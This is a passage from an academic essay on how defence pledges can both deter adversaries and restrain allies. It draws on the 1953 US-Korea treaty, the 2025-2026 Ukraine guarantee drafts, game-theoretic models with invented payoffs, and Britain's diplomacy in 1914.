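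Eight days later he approved a policy paper with more detailed threats, Lay's *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea*. Under the paper, if South Korea attacked, the United States would end all economic and military aid, withhold supplies from the South Korean forces and, where feasible, block their offensive. It would also tell the Communist side that the United Nations Command, the American-led force in Korea, still accepted the armistice.

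Washington wanted a formal promise from Rhee not to attack "at any time", as Bowie (1953) reminded Dulles in *Proposed reply by the President to President Rhee*. Rhee gave only part of that assurance. In August he agreed not to use force to unite Korea while a planned political conference was in session. In November, according to Nixon's account in the State Department records, he pledged to inform Eisenhower before any unilateral action. Nixon pressed him for an agreement to act together.

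In *President Eisenhower to the President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee)*, Eisenhower (1954) settled for less, welcoming the promise of advance notice and relying on Nixon's impression that Rhee would not attack. Within days the CIA (1954) reported that Rhee had refused, in his draft reply, to rule out unilateral action. The report also suggested that Rhee knew a war for unification might end with the Communists ruling the whole country, so the threat to leave him on his own may have had some effect.

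Rhee then tried to change the trigger. A July 1954 review in the CIA's *NSC 170/1* (1954) records that South Korea had refused to bring the treaty into force in May, wanting a clause that committed the United States to support a campaign to drive Chinese troops out of North Korea. Washington refused, and the treaty took effect that November without the clause. The reviewers thought a South Korean attack unlikely for the time being, particularly because Rhee hoped the United States would strengthen his army. A September 1954 draft agreement in the State Department files would also have kept South Korean forces under the operational control of the United Nations Command.

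Rhee never marched north. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) argues that the United States built tight bilateral alliances in East Asia partly to restrain leaders like him, and it signed a treaty with Taiwan in 1954 with similar worries in mind. The Korean records fit that argument, but they do not show that the treaty's wording was the main restraint on Rhee. He also depended on American money and supplies, and American commanders had authority over his troops. The State Department's *Note by the Executive Secretary to the National Security Council* shows that, after the treaty took effect, officials were still planning for an attack ordered by Rhee.

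### The guarantee drafted for Ukraine

In November 2025 the United States presented Ukraine with a 28-point plan for ending the war with Russia. Point 10 contained an American guarantee that Ukraine could lose through its own actions. In the version published in Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025), Ukraine "will lose the guarantee" if it invades Russia, and the guarantee also becomes invalid if Ukraine launches a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause".

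The version in The Star's *Draft of U.S.-backed peace proposal for Ukraine* (2025) omits "without cause", so a Ukrainian missile fired at Moscow in response to a Russian attack on Kyiv would make the guarantee "null and void". Under the Axios wording, Ukraine could argue that it had cause, but point 10 does not specify who would decide.

The invasion clause makes no exception for self-defence in either version. In August 2024, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine could lose its guarantee if it mounted a similar operation in a future war that Russia had started. The clause also leaves Russia's border unclear, because the plan provided for recognition of territory that Russia had taken. An attempt to recover that land might count as an invasion. The Senate's understanding on Korea had dealt with this problem by making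 American recognition the test of which territory counted as South Korea's.

If Russia invaded, the plan promised a "decisive coordinated military response", though CBS News noted that it did not specify what kind. A separate American draft covered only a "significant, deliberate, and sustained" Russian attack, according to Axios' *Trump peace plan for Ukraine includes NATO-style security guarantee* (2025). This threshold would keep a border skirmish or a stray missile from drawing the United States into a war. But if both drafts had taken effect, a single Ukrainian missile could have ended the guarantee even though a single Russian missile would not have triggered it.

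The clauses also go further than the Korean condition, because a violation would end Ukraine's guarantee altogether. A South Korean attack would not have triggered the 1953 treaty, but the treaty would have remained in force for later wars. The threat of losing the guarantee deters Ukrainian recklessness more strongly, but it also gives Russia a reason to provoke a violation, and once the guarantee ended it could no longer restrain Ukraine.

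The condition changed in the 20-point draft that President Volodymyr Zelensky made public in December 2025. The guarantee would lapse if Ukraine attacked Russia or opened fire on Russian territory without provocation. The new condition covered all of Russia instead of two cities, but it allowed Ukraine to return fire. That month, American envoys offered Ukraine "Article Five-like" guarantees and said the guarantees would go to the Senate, according to Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026).

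The terms were still unsettled almost a year later. On 20 October 2026 Zelensky said an American envoy would take written proposals for guarantees to Russia, according to UA.News' *The U.S. has offered Ukraine security guarantees modeled after NATO's*. In November Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said Trump was open to guarantees modelled on Article 5. Zoria (2026) reports in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* that any guarantee would have to go to Congress and was unlikely ever to be used, and that Kyiv had not yet seen a written commitment. Trump said he did not want to discuss guarantees until there was a deal.

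Kushner's conditions also included verifiable mutual obligations, military transparency and permanent channels for crisis communication, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Trump ar putea oferi Ucrainei garanții de securitate*. The mutual obligations could limit what Ukraine may do. But no government had published a final text by 25 November, according to Fakti's *The Atlantic*, so it is not publicly known whether a voiding clause remains.

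### Deciding who started the war

A pledge that depends on who attacked first requires evidence of who did. Fighting often begins with an exchange of fire along a disputed line, after which each side blames the other, and the defender may have only hours to decide whom to believe. Monitors can help provide that evidence. The Korean armistice, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1953), provided for a supervisory commission and inspection teams from neutral countries.

 

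Within a year that system was failing. According to the July 1954 review, the American commander was observing the limits on new military equipment while the Communist side was not. American officials hoped that the Swiss and Swedish members would withdraw, which would leave the commission unable to function. Monitoring works only if the monitors have access to both sides and governments accept their findings. Even good monitors can establish only who crossed a line or fired a missile, and may be able to report little about months of threats beforehand.

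The adversary may also stage the incident. In November 1939 the Soviet Union accused Finland of shelling the border village of Mainila, renounced their non-aggression pact and invaded. Historians now generally blame the Soviet side for the shelling. The missile clause in the 28-point plan would be especially vulnerable to a staged incident, because a single explosion in Moscow could end the guarantee.

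The guarantee could stay in force until the defender itself finds that the ally's government ordered a serious attack. The ally's offence would then have to meet much the same threshold as the adversary's, which makes a staged incident less useful. But an inquiry takes time that an ally under attack may not have, and a defender that wants to stay out can prolong it.

Governments can disagree about whether an attack was "unprovoked" even when they agree on the facts. If an ally blockades a port, arms rebels or masses troops on a border, and its enemy then fires first, one government may say the ally provoked the attack while another says the enemy used the ally's actions as an excuse. Drafters can instead use a test that is easier to observe, such as where the attack happens or how many enemies the ally faces, but the ally can then provoke its enemy in any way the test does not cover.

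Consultation gives the defender a chance to object before matters go that far. Britain and Japan agreed in 1902 to communicate "fully and frankly" whenever either thought its interests were in danger. This duty helps only if the ally speaks up early and the defender can stop the ally from acting. Rhee's promise to inform Eisenhower would have given Washington advance warning but no right to block him.

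Finally, a defender may fight even when the treaty does not require it to. In July 1914 Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Russia had attacked neither empire, so the 1879 alliance did not oblige Germany to act, but Germany did not want its main ally to be weakened. If an ally expects such support, the condition gives it little reason to avoid starting a fight.

American officials saw the same problem in Korea. According to a 1953 policy paper in the State Department records, joining a war that Rhee had started would in effect let him decide whether the United States went to war, but withdrawing would mean losing Korea to the Communists. The policy that Eisenhower approved therefore kept the United States out of Rhee's war unless the Communists attacked American forces in strength or their attacks on South Korea seriously threatened the United Nations Command. With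 American troops near the front, Rhee could reasonably have hoped that a Communist counter-attack would bring them in.

A defender can make it easier to stay out by controlling the ally's supplies, taking command of its forces or moving its own troops away from the front. But an ally that has lost its supplies may be unable to defend itself when the enemy strikes back, an ally can take back command of its army, and moving troops away weakens deterrence. Fakti, citing the Kyiv Independent, reports that American negotiators have ruled out stationing troops or building bases in Ukraine. That would make it easier for the United States to stay out of a renewed war, whether Ukraine or Russia restarted it.

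## Leaving it uncertain whether help will come: the theory

A conditional pledge works badly when the defender cannot tell who started the war, or would join regardless of who started it. The defender can instead leave both sides unsure whether it will fight at all. Many deterrence theorists have seen this as a mistake, because a threat the defender might not carry out seems a poor way to stop an attack.

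### The objection to half-commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) considers threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. Suppose a defender threatens to fight if the adversary attacks its ally. If the attack comes anyway, the threat has failed, and the defender may now prefer to avoid the war. Because the adversary can foresee this, the threat will deter only if the defender has left itself little choice about carrying it out, for instance by staking its reputation on fighting or by stationing troops where they could not escape the battle. Schelling suggests that defence treaties between strong and weak states may be best understood as a way for the strong state to get rid of "an embarrassing freedom of choice".

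On this view, any freedom the defender keeps weakens the pledge. An adversary that sees a loophole will expect the defender to use it, since by then both will want to avoid the fight. Schelling gives an example from the Marshall Plan in *An Essay on Bargaining*, the article on which this part of the book is based. In 1950 the American agency in charge announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and the announcement was hard to believe. In the book Schelling added a military example, the American pledges to Taiwan of the mid-1950s, which left unclear whether the United States would defend the small island of Quemoy.

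A defender that says it "may" fight is also saying that it may not. Schelling adds that if the adversary then attacks and the defender does nothing, its inaction confirms the suspicion that it will stay out whenever it has a free choice.

Fearon reached a similar conclusion with a formal model of how leaders signal their intentions. According to Benson, Fearon was puzzled by partial commitments because governments often make them, yet in his model they do not occur in equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. A defender that means to fight has good reason to do whatever is needed to convince the adversary. An adversary that sees a half-hearted signal will therefore conclude that the defender does not mean to fight, and will attack.

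The emphasis on firm commitments has lasted. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on American security commitments, presents tying one's hands as Schelling's way of making those commitments credible after 1945. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, however, criticises models of deterrence for assuming that a commitment either exists or does not. It models military moves that both cost money and tie a leader's hands, and finds that bluffing can occur in equilibrium.

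### Benson's reply

Benson answers that Schelling and Fearon leave out how the ally reacts. In Fearon's model, only an unwilling defender has a reason to hedge, so hedging reveals that the defender is unwilling. But if hedging also discourages the ally from provoking a war, a defender that is willing to fight for an innocent ally has a reason to hedge too. The adversary can no longer treat a hedge as proof that the defender will stay out. Benson concludes that a weak signal could survive in equilibrium if it influences the ally and the adversary knows that it does.

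This explains why a sensible government might make a partial commitment, but it does not justify every vague promise. The adversary must still think intervention likely enough that an attack is not worth the risk, and a promise can easily be too vague for that.

Schelling saw uses for threats that carry only a chance of punishment, which he called "fractional". Any threat can fail, perhaps because the threatener has misjudged its opponent, and the threatener may then have to carry it out and suffer greatly itself. If a 60% chance of punishment would deter as well as certain punishment, the lower figure is better, because the threatener will have to punish less often when deterrence fails. A lower chance may also reduce the risk of punishing someone who has complied, since a watchdog that is more likely to bite burglars may also be more likely to bite innocent passers-by.

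Schelling's reasons for keeping the probability that a threat is carried out below one concern how a failed or accidental threat harms the threatener. Benson adds the ally's behaviour as another reason. Schelling and Benson agree more than their remarks about Taiwan suggest. Schelling mainly objects to pledges that leave the decision in the defender's hands, and he accepts that a threat can work when the decision is partly out of the defender's control.

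### Committing to a chance

Benson intends a probabilistic pledge to be as credible as an ordinary promise. If the chance of intervention is 70%, the defender would fight in seven out of ten such wars.

Bluffing is different because a bluffer misrepresents what it intends to do. A weak defender may promise firmly to fight while planning to back down, or a strong one may sound half-hearted to restrain its ally while intending to fight. Benson does not build his theory on either kind of bluff, partly because both are hard to find in the record. States usually keep their alliance commitments, and few if any treaties promise so little help that nobody could believe in them.

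A weak signal may also have nothing to do with restraint. In the last months of the Chinese civil war, the Truman administration gave the Chinese Nationalists feeble financial support. Benson, following the political scientist Thomas Christensen, explains that the administration wanted to abandon a losing side but had to appease the Nationalists' supporters in Washington. The weak support should therefore not be read as a plan to restrain both sides in the war.

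A probabilistic pledge also does not require the defender to tell each side something different. Snyder noted that such messages could leak. Benson adds that each side has reason to doubt them, because both know that the defender has a motive to tell them different things and could not act on both messages in a war. A public pledge that keeps both sides uncertain avoids this problem, though the defender can still reinforce it with private messages.

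It is harder to explain how a government can commit itself to fighting with only some probability. If it waits until war breaks out and then does what it prefers, others will try to predict its choice from its interests, and they may do so with confidence. However vague the treaty is, a defender will look almost certain to fight if it plainly cares about the ally's territory, and almost certain to stay out if it has nothing at stake.

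The defender can leave its intervention to real chance only by letting something outside its control affect the decision. In Benson's deliberately odd example, the defender promises to intervene if two world leaders picked at random are both taller than a third leader, which would happen about one time in three. More practically, the defender can hand the decision to an outside body, as many alliances do.

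Schelling also recommends delegation, but to make punishment more certain. His ideal agent earns a salary or a reputation by carrying out threats and suffers none of the further consequences. Benson's arrangement needs a body whose decision is hard to predict, which is difficult to maintain in practice. A legislature or council will learn something about how the war began, and it will probably be more willing to help a victim than a provocateur. Help then depends partly on whether the ally provoked the war, as it would under a conditional pledge. The government may also find ways to influence the vote, or to send weapons and advisers after losing it.

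Another source of chance is the danger that a crisis will get out of control. Schelling argues that when rival forces are on alert, a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that neither government has chosen. This danger adds to deterrence because even an adversary that doubts the defender would deliberately go to war has to take it into account. It is much less useful for restraining the ally, because the ally can count on the same danger and the defender cannot easily remove it when the ally is to blame.

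### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose that the defender will either fight with full force or stay out, and that everyone agrees on the probability *p* that it will fight. Peace is worth 0 to all three states. The other payoffs, which are also invented, are these:

| If there is a war | The defender fights | The defender stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Loses 40 | Gains 60 |
| Ally | Gains 20 | Loses 80 |

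For the adversary, starting a war is worth 60(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 60 − 100*p*, so it has nothing to gain by attacking if *p* is at least 0.6. For the ally, starting a war is worth 20*p* − 80(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 80, so it has nothing to gain if *p* is at most 0.8. Any probability between 0.6 and 0.8 deters the adversary and restrains the ally. At 0.7, each would expect to lose 10 by starting a war.

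Both clear policies do worse. The ally gains 20 by starting a war if the defender is certain to fight, and the adversary gains 60 if the defender is certain to stay out.

The lower limit is the one Schelling derived for fractional threats. The chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the loss from being punished divided by the gain from getting away with it. Here *X* is 40/60, which again gives 0.6. The upper limit comes from adding an ally that could itself start the war.

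If the ally's gain from a war fought with help rises from 20 to 80, it stands to gain as much with help as it would lose alone, so it holds back only if *p* is at most 0.5. The adversary still attacks unless *p* is at least 0.6, so no probability restrains both. In general, a workable *p* exists only if the product of the two possible gains is no greater than the product of the two possible losses. Raising the ally's gain to 80 increases the product of the gains from 1,200 (60 times 20) to 4,800 (60 times 80), while the product of the losses stays at 3,200 (40 times 80). With the other numbers fixed, uncertainty cannot restrain both once the ally's gain exceeds about 53.

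Real states will not agree on *p*. In the original example, the defender needs the adversary to put *p* at 0.6 or more and the ally to put it at 0.8 or less. It does no harm if the adversary overestimates *p* and the ally underestimates it. But if both are optimistic, with the ally putting *p* at 0.9 and the adversary putting it at 0.5, both have a reason to attack. Vague wording makes such differences more likely, since each side can read into it what it hopes to find.

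The example also leaves out bargaining. An adversary that expects to lose may make concessions instead of fighting, as discussed in the first section. Suppose the two sides can transfer something that is worth the same to both, and the ally's gain is again 20, as it was originally. If the defender is certain to fight, the ally will demand at least 20 and the adversary will concede up to 40, so they can avoid war, but only by changing the status quo in the ally's favour. If the defender is certain to stay out, the ally must give up between 60 and 80 to avoid war. At a probability of 0.7, neither side will give up more than 10, and both would accept the status quo.

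Benson (2012), in *A Theory of Commitment Design*, claims a similar advantage for ambiguity. States that are unsure whether the defender will intervene have reason to moderate their demands, which can produce a settlement the defender likes better. A defender that wants to preserve the status quo might therefore choose a probabilistic pledge even if a firm one would also avoid war.

Bargaining does not solve the problem when the ally's gain is 80. If the defender is certain to fight, the ally will demand at least 80 for keeping the peace, but the adversary would rather fight and lose 40 than concede that much. War is attractive to the ally because the defender bears much of the burden of the fighting.

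### When a condition works better

Suppose the ally's gain is still 80, so that no single probability works. Suppose also that the defender promises to fight only if it judges that the adversary began the war, and keeps this promise. Its judgement is wrong with probability *e*, whichever side began the war.

If the adversary attacks, the defender fights with probability 1 − *e*. This has to be at least 0.6 to deter the adversary, so *e* can be no more than 0.4. If the ally attacks, the defender fights only by mistake, with probability *e*, which must be no more than 0.5 to restrain the ally. The pledge therefore does both as long as the defender is wrong no more than 40% of the time.

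A defender that often misjudges which side attacked could still keep the peace, because a conditional pledge makes its intervention more likely when the adversary attacks than when the ally does. If the defender errs 20% of the time, it has an 80% chance of intervening against an attacking adversary but only a 20% chance of helping an attacking ally. Under a purely probabilistic pledge, the two chances would be equal. They are also equal if the error rate reaches 50%, because the defender's judgment is then no better than a coin toss.

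| Pledge | Result if the ally could gain 20 | Result if the ally could gain 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain help | Ally has reason to attack | Ally has reason to attack |
| 70% chance of help | Neither has reason to attack | Ally has reason to attack |
| Help if the adversary is judged to have begun the war, 20% error | Neither has reason to attack | Neither has reason to attack |
| The same condition, 45% error | Adversary has reason to attack | Adversary has reason to attack |

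A condition is therefore better when the defender can usually tell who attacked, especially if the ally could gain a lot from a war. Uncertainty is better when the defender would often blame the wrong side and the ally has little to gain. If the ally could gain 80 and the defender is wrong 45% of the time, neither approach works. Combining them helps only slightly. A defender that always fights when it blames the adversary, and fights 10% of the time when it blames the ally, can tolerate an error rate of about 44%.

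The error rate also depends on how the two sides try to mislead the defender. An adversary can stage an incident to make an innocent ally look guilty. If it succeeds half the time, attacking is worth 10 to it (half of 60, less half of 40), and the condition has failed. An ally can hide its own provocations. If it deceives the defender 60% of the time and stands to gain 80, starting a war is worth 16 to it. A drafter should therefore ask how well the defender could identify the attacker when both sides are trying to mislead it. The defender may do much worse then than in an ordinary border incident.

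The calculation also assumes that the defender would stay out of a war it blamed on its ally. American planners doubted they could stay out in Korea. If the ally thinks the defender would probably be drawn in anyway, it may put its chance of help well above *e*, even when the defender identifies the attacker correctly.

### Choosing a design

Benson uses three formal models to analyze the defender's choice of commitment. The defender chooses a type of commitment before the ally and the adversary begin to bargain. If bargaining fails and war follows, the defender then decides how much help to send. In the first model, only the adversary can start the bargaining, and the defender can see every action that leads to war. A later version lets either side start the bargaining, which makes a truly conditional commitment possible because the defender can respond differently depending on who acted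 first.

In Benson's theory the best design depends on four things, and Benson (2012), in *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design*, draws predictions from the theory about which treaties states will write:

- **The defender's power compared with that of the ally and the adversary.** A weak ally with a much stronger defender is more likely to receive a probabilistic pledge, while a more powerful ally is more likely to receive a conditional one.
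- **How much the defender values the ally's security.** The more it cares, the less it needs to hedge.
- **Whether the defender and the ally want the same settlement of the dispute.** If they want different outcomes, a probabilistic pledge becomes more likely.
- **Whether the defender can observe the hostile actions that lead to war.** If it cannot, probabilistic and unconditional pledges become more attractive than conditional ones.

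The invented numbers illustrate one reason why a strong defender might choose uncertainty. Suppose a more powerful defender raises the adversary's loss from 40 to 140 and the ally's gain from 20 to 80. A 30% chance of intervention now deters the adversary, because losing would be so much worse, and the ally is restrained as long as the chance is no more than 50%. Any chance between 30% and 50% therefore does both. The defender's power makes the ally bolder, but it also lets the defender deter with a smaller chance of fighting. If that power encouraged the ally without adding much to the adversary's fear, there might be no such range.

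Observability matters for the same reason as the error rate, since a condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether the ally has met it. Hidden actions also favour unconditional pledges, presumably because a defender that cares a great deal about the ally but cannot police its behaviour may prefer to accept some provocation in return for firm deterrence.

Benson's predictions concern tendencies across many treaties, so a government cannot get a figure for *p* from them. It would have to estimate what each side expects to gain and lose, which both sides have reason to conceal.

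### When a bolder ally deters

*Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* describes a situation in which an ally's greater boldness, treated so far as a danger, prevents war, and in which the partners should encourage it.

In the model, two states threatened by the same adversary can promise each other aid. The adversary then enters a crisis with one of them and decides whether to threaten it. If it does, that state must either give up what is at stake or fight. Only that state knows how great a burden fighting would be, so the adversary has to guess whether it will resist. In the basic version, aid relieves part of that burden but does not change who is likely to win.

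In an invented example, a threatened state, the ally, holds something worth 100, and an adversary demands half of it. If they fight, the adversary has a 40% chance of taking everything, but its losses from fighting would be 50, so on balance it expects to lose 10. The ally expects to keep 60, minus its own losses from fighting, which are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Since it keeps 50 by giving in, it will fight only if those losses are below 10, which happens one time in five. The adversary therefore has a strong reason to make the threat, which is worth 38 to it on average.

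Now suppose another state, the defender, has promised aid worth 35. The ally will fight if its cost is below 45, which happens nine times in ten. The adversary would now lose 4 on average by making the threat, so it leaves the ally alone. The promise deters the adversary by making the ally more willing to fight, since war itself is no worse for the adversary than before. This is moral hazard, because the ally would now fight wars that it would have avoided without the aid.

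Because the adversary makes no threat, the defender never has to send the aid. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay call the gain from avoiding the conflict a "deterrence surplus", which the partners can share. They find that when aid can deter attacks on both partners, the two will always agree on enough aid to deter those attacks.

This holds only if war would leave the adversary worse off. If fighting reduced its payoff by only 30 in the example, it would expect to gain 10 even against an ally certain to resist, so the ally's resolve could not deter it. Aid would then only lead the ally to fight when it would have done better to give in, and the defender would share the losses. In the basic model, two states in this position make no alliance. The result is more favorable if aid also improves the chance of victory, because aid may then benefit the ally more than it harms the defender.

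If an alliance can protect only one of the partners, that partner has to offer the other something in return. The article uses this case to interpret the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia believed that even a nominal alliance with France would deter Germany from attacking it, but neither government thought the alliance would also protect France. France promised 1.3 million troops against Germany. Russia promised 700,000 to 800,000, about half its fighting force, although it feared that France might start a war over Alsace-Lorraine. Snyder had found it puzzling that the terms as a whole favoured France, which seemed to need the alliance more. In the model, Russia promises troops in exchange for its own security. This interpretation is plausible, but it illustrates the model rather than testing it, because the model was fitted to one treaty after the event.

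The model's assumptions limit how widely the result applies. In the model, partners always keep their promises, so there is no risk of abandonment. The adversary always moves first, and the threatened state can only resist or give in. It cannot start a war or make demands of its own. If the ally in the earlier example could not attack, *p* would have no upper limit, and certain help would be the safest promise. The article therefore does not contradict Benson's case for ambiguity, which concerns allies that might use a pledge to change the status quo.

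Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay also accept a criticism of the moral hazard literature made by Robert Rauchhaus and others. Many studies blame a war on an emboldened ally without explaining why the adversary did not back down when it saw the ally grow bolder. Any claim that a pledge caused a war needs such an explanation. For example, the adversary may have underestimated the chance of intervention, or the ally may have wanted more than the adversary would concede.

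Snyder's remedy for an overconfident ally was to make it less sure of help. If the ally only wants to resist threats, this uncertainty can stop the pledge from deterring the adversary. Promised aid of 35 that has only a 50% chance of arriving is worth 17.5 to the ally on average. The ally will then resist in 55% of cases instead of 90%, and the adversary can expect to gain 17 from making the threat instead of losing 4.

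## Britain's vague pledge of 1914 and its open-ended pledge of 1939

In July 1914 the British government would not say whether it would fight beside France and Russia. In March 1939 it promised Poland full support and let the Poles judge when they needed it. Germany went to war both times, so critics have blamed the First World War on British vagueness and the Second on a rash British promise.

### What Grey told each side

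France and Russia were military allies. Britain had looser agreements with France (the Entente Cordiale, 1904) and Russia (an entente, 1907), but had not promised military help in either. British and French officers had nonetheless discussed how they might fight Germany together. In November 1912 Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, wrote to Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, that these talks left each government free to decide whether to help the other by force. The letter committed the two governments only to consult at once if either expected an unprovoked attack. Grey read it to Parliament in August 1914, in a speech that The Lonsdale Battalion reproduces.

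Grey would not promise Germany neutrality either. In March 1912 he wrote to his ambassador in Berlin that Britain was free to act as it chose, but that it might be unable to "sit still" if Germany tried to crush France.

After the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne was murdered in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary prepared to attack Serbia with German backing, and Russia supported Serbia. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, describes much of what Grey said over the following weeks:

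- **9 July:** Grey told Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, that Britain would in no case side with the aggressor in a continental war.
- **29 July:** The cabinet "decided not to decide", as one minister put it. Grey warned Lichnowsky not to count on British neutrality, but the French and Russians learned that Britain had no obligation to intervene.
- **30 July:** Grey rejected a German request for neutrality. Germany had offered to take no French territory in Europe, and to respect Belgium's integrity if Belgium did not side against it. Britain also refused to give Cambon a definite promise to fight, according to The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*.
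- **1 August:** Lichnowsky misread a conversation with Grey as an offer of neutrality if Germany left France alone.
- **4 August:** With German troops entering Belgium, Britain demanded that they stop. Germany ignored the ultimatum, and Britain went to war.

On 29 July, then, each side heard the answer it liked least, which is much what Snyder recommended.

Restraint was only part of Grey's motive. He thought Britain could not afford to let Germany defeat France, but by Mombauer's count only he and Winston Churchill favoured intervention on 29 July. In his memoirs, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Edward Grey*, he recalled thinking it "very doubtful" that the cabinet, Parliament and the country would agree with him. He expected to resign if they did not. He also feared that Russia would tire of Britain and come to terms with Germany, so he could not promise neutrality without risking the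 ententes.

Much of the ambiguity was therefore honest, because Grey could not say what Britain would do before the cabinet had decided. Britain's position resembled Benson's probabilistic pledge in that the outcome depended on a vote nobody could predict, although no British government had designed it that way.

### Zagare and Kilgour's model of the crisis

Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, ask whether keeping both sides guessing could have been a rational policy. Their game has three players and proceeds in four steps:

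1. The adversary accepts the status quo or makes a demand of the ally.
2. The ally gives in or holds firm.
3. If the ally holds firm, the defender supports it or abandons it.
4. If the defender supports the ally, the adversary backs down or goes to war. If the defender abandons it, the ally must give in, but it can also realign, which means leaving the defender for another partner.

They give each outcome an invented value for each player:

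| Outcome | Defender | Ally | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Adversary makes a demand, then backs down | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ally gives in at once | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Defender abandons the ally, which stays loyal | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| War | 1 | 4 | 1 or −1 |
| Defender abandons the ally, which realigns | 0 | 1 or −1 | 8 |

Two of the values depend on facts that only one player knows. An adversary is "determined" if it values war at 1 and would rather fight than back down, and "hesitant" if it values war at −1 and would back down. An ally is "disloyal" if it values realigning at 1 and would leave a defender that let it down, and "loyal" if it values realigning at −1 and would stay.

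If the adversary is determined, supporting the ally means war, which is worth 1 to the defender. Abandoning the ally is worth 2 if the ally stays in the alliance and 0 if it leaves. The defender therefore prefers to fight only if it thinks the ally is more than 50% likely to leave if abandoned.

If everyone believes from the start that the ally would probably leave, the defender is sure to help and the ally is sure to hold firm. Even a determined adversary then makes no demand, because a demand would lead to a war worth 1 to it, while the status quo is worth 4. A clear commitment therefore keeps the peace.

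If the ally would probably stay, a promise of certain help is no longer believable, but the defender still cannot safely abandon an ally that resists. A disloyal ally has less to lose from being let down, so resistance suggests that the ally may be disloyal. Loyal allies know this and sometimes resist too, hoping the defender will mistake them for disloyal ones.

In the resulting equilibrium, the defender helps just often enough to make a loyal ally indifferent between resisting and giving in. If the adversary is known to be determined, the defender helps half the time. A loyal ally that resists then has an even chance of a payoff of 4 or 0, which averages 2, the same as it gets by giving in. In the other equilibria of this kind that Zagare and Kilgour consider plausible, the payoffs imply a chance of help between about 44% and 50%.

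This uncertainty sometimes deters a hesitant adversary but never a determined one, which makes its demand in the hope that the ally will give in or the defender will stand aside. Zagare and Kilgour treat Germany as the adversary, France as the ally and Britain as the defender. They conclude that Grey's policy was rational but was bound to fail once Germany preferred war to backing down. The policy had seemed to work in 1905 and 1911, when Germany challenged France over Morocco and then retreated.

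However, the model does not entirely justify British policy. In the model, even a determined adversary prefers the status quo to war, so certainty of British help would have deterred Germany. Zagare and Kilgour answer that nobody would have believed a firm promise of help in July 1914, because Britain was at best barely willing to fight. That is a reasonable account of the cabinet, but it conflicts with the model's assumption that everyone knows the defender would rather fight than lose its ally. They also allow that Germany may have preferred a general war even to the status quo, in which case no British promise would have deterred it. They do not think the evidence can settle whether Germany had that preference.

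In this model, as in the one by Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, the ally cannot start a quarrel, so the model is of little use for understanding an ally that uses a pledge to seek new territory.

### Does the ally need somewhere else to go?

Benson objects that the result holds only if the ally can punish the defender by realigning and the defender does not know whether the ally would. He notes that many allies, such as Taiwan, have no other protector, and therefore considers the model too restrictive to explain ambiguous pledges in general.

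The assumption does not fit 1914 perfectly either. Zagare and Kilgour concede that France seems to have had no choice like the ally's decision to realign, so they substitute Britain's uncertainty about what would follow if it abandoned France. Mombauer's evidence partly fills this gap by showing that Britain did fear losing its partners. On 1 August Cambon threatened that if France survived without British help, "we shall not move a finger" to save Britain from Germany later. In March the British ambassador in St Petersburg had warned that Russia would stop counting Britain as a friend if Britain did not support it when asked. However, the model leaves out Russia, the partner most able to realign.

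Timothy Crawford makes almost the opposite claim in *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003). He argues that a third state can hold back two rivals when they have no good alternatives to its support, and tends to fail when they do. On his account, Grey's ambiguity followed a coherent strategy but gave Britain little leverage, because France could rely on Russia and Germany could rely on Austria-Hungary.

Zagare and Kilgour reply that Crawford would need to show that the same policy succeeded in similar crises where the rivals lacked such partners. They doubt that a lack of Austrian support would have kept Germany out of a war with France, since Austria-Hungary added little to German strength in the west. But this assumes that the Franco-German conflict could have arisen on its own. In 1914 Germany went to war to support Austria-Hungary, and its war plan began with an attack on France because France was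 Russia's ally.

The disagreement is partly about which state the defender is trying to influence. An ally with another protector is harder to restrain because it can do without the defender's help. But the risk of losing that ally gives the defender a stronger reason to fight, so the adversary is more likely to believe that it will. An ally's having good alternatives could therefore both weaken restraint, as Crawford expects, and strengthen deterrence, as Zagare and Kilgour expect.

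### Would a clear warning have stopped Germany?

Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister in 1914, later wrote that Britain might have prevented the war by announcing its solidarity with France and Russia in time. David Lloyd George, who had sat in the cabinet with Grey, made a similar charge in his memoirs. Sir Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, thought on 25 July that Germany might hesitate if it expected to fight Britain too, though Mombauer notes that Crowe had changed his mind by 31 July.

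Some evidence suggests that Britain's position mattered in Berlin. In March 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had predicted that Britain would probably stay neutral at the start of a continental war. Mombauer cites the historian Jörn Leonhard's argument that Grey's offers to mediate encouraged hopes of British neutrality. After Lichnowsky reported the warning of 29 July, Bethmann Hollweg pressed Vienna to accept mediation, though he soon dropped the effort. When Britain briefly seemed to be offering neutrality on 1 August, the Germans temporarily changed their deployment plan.

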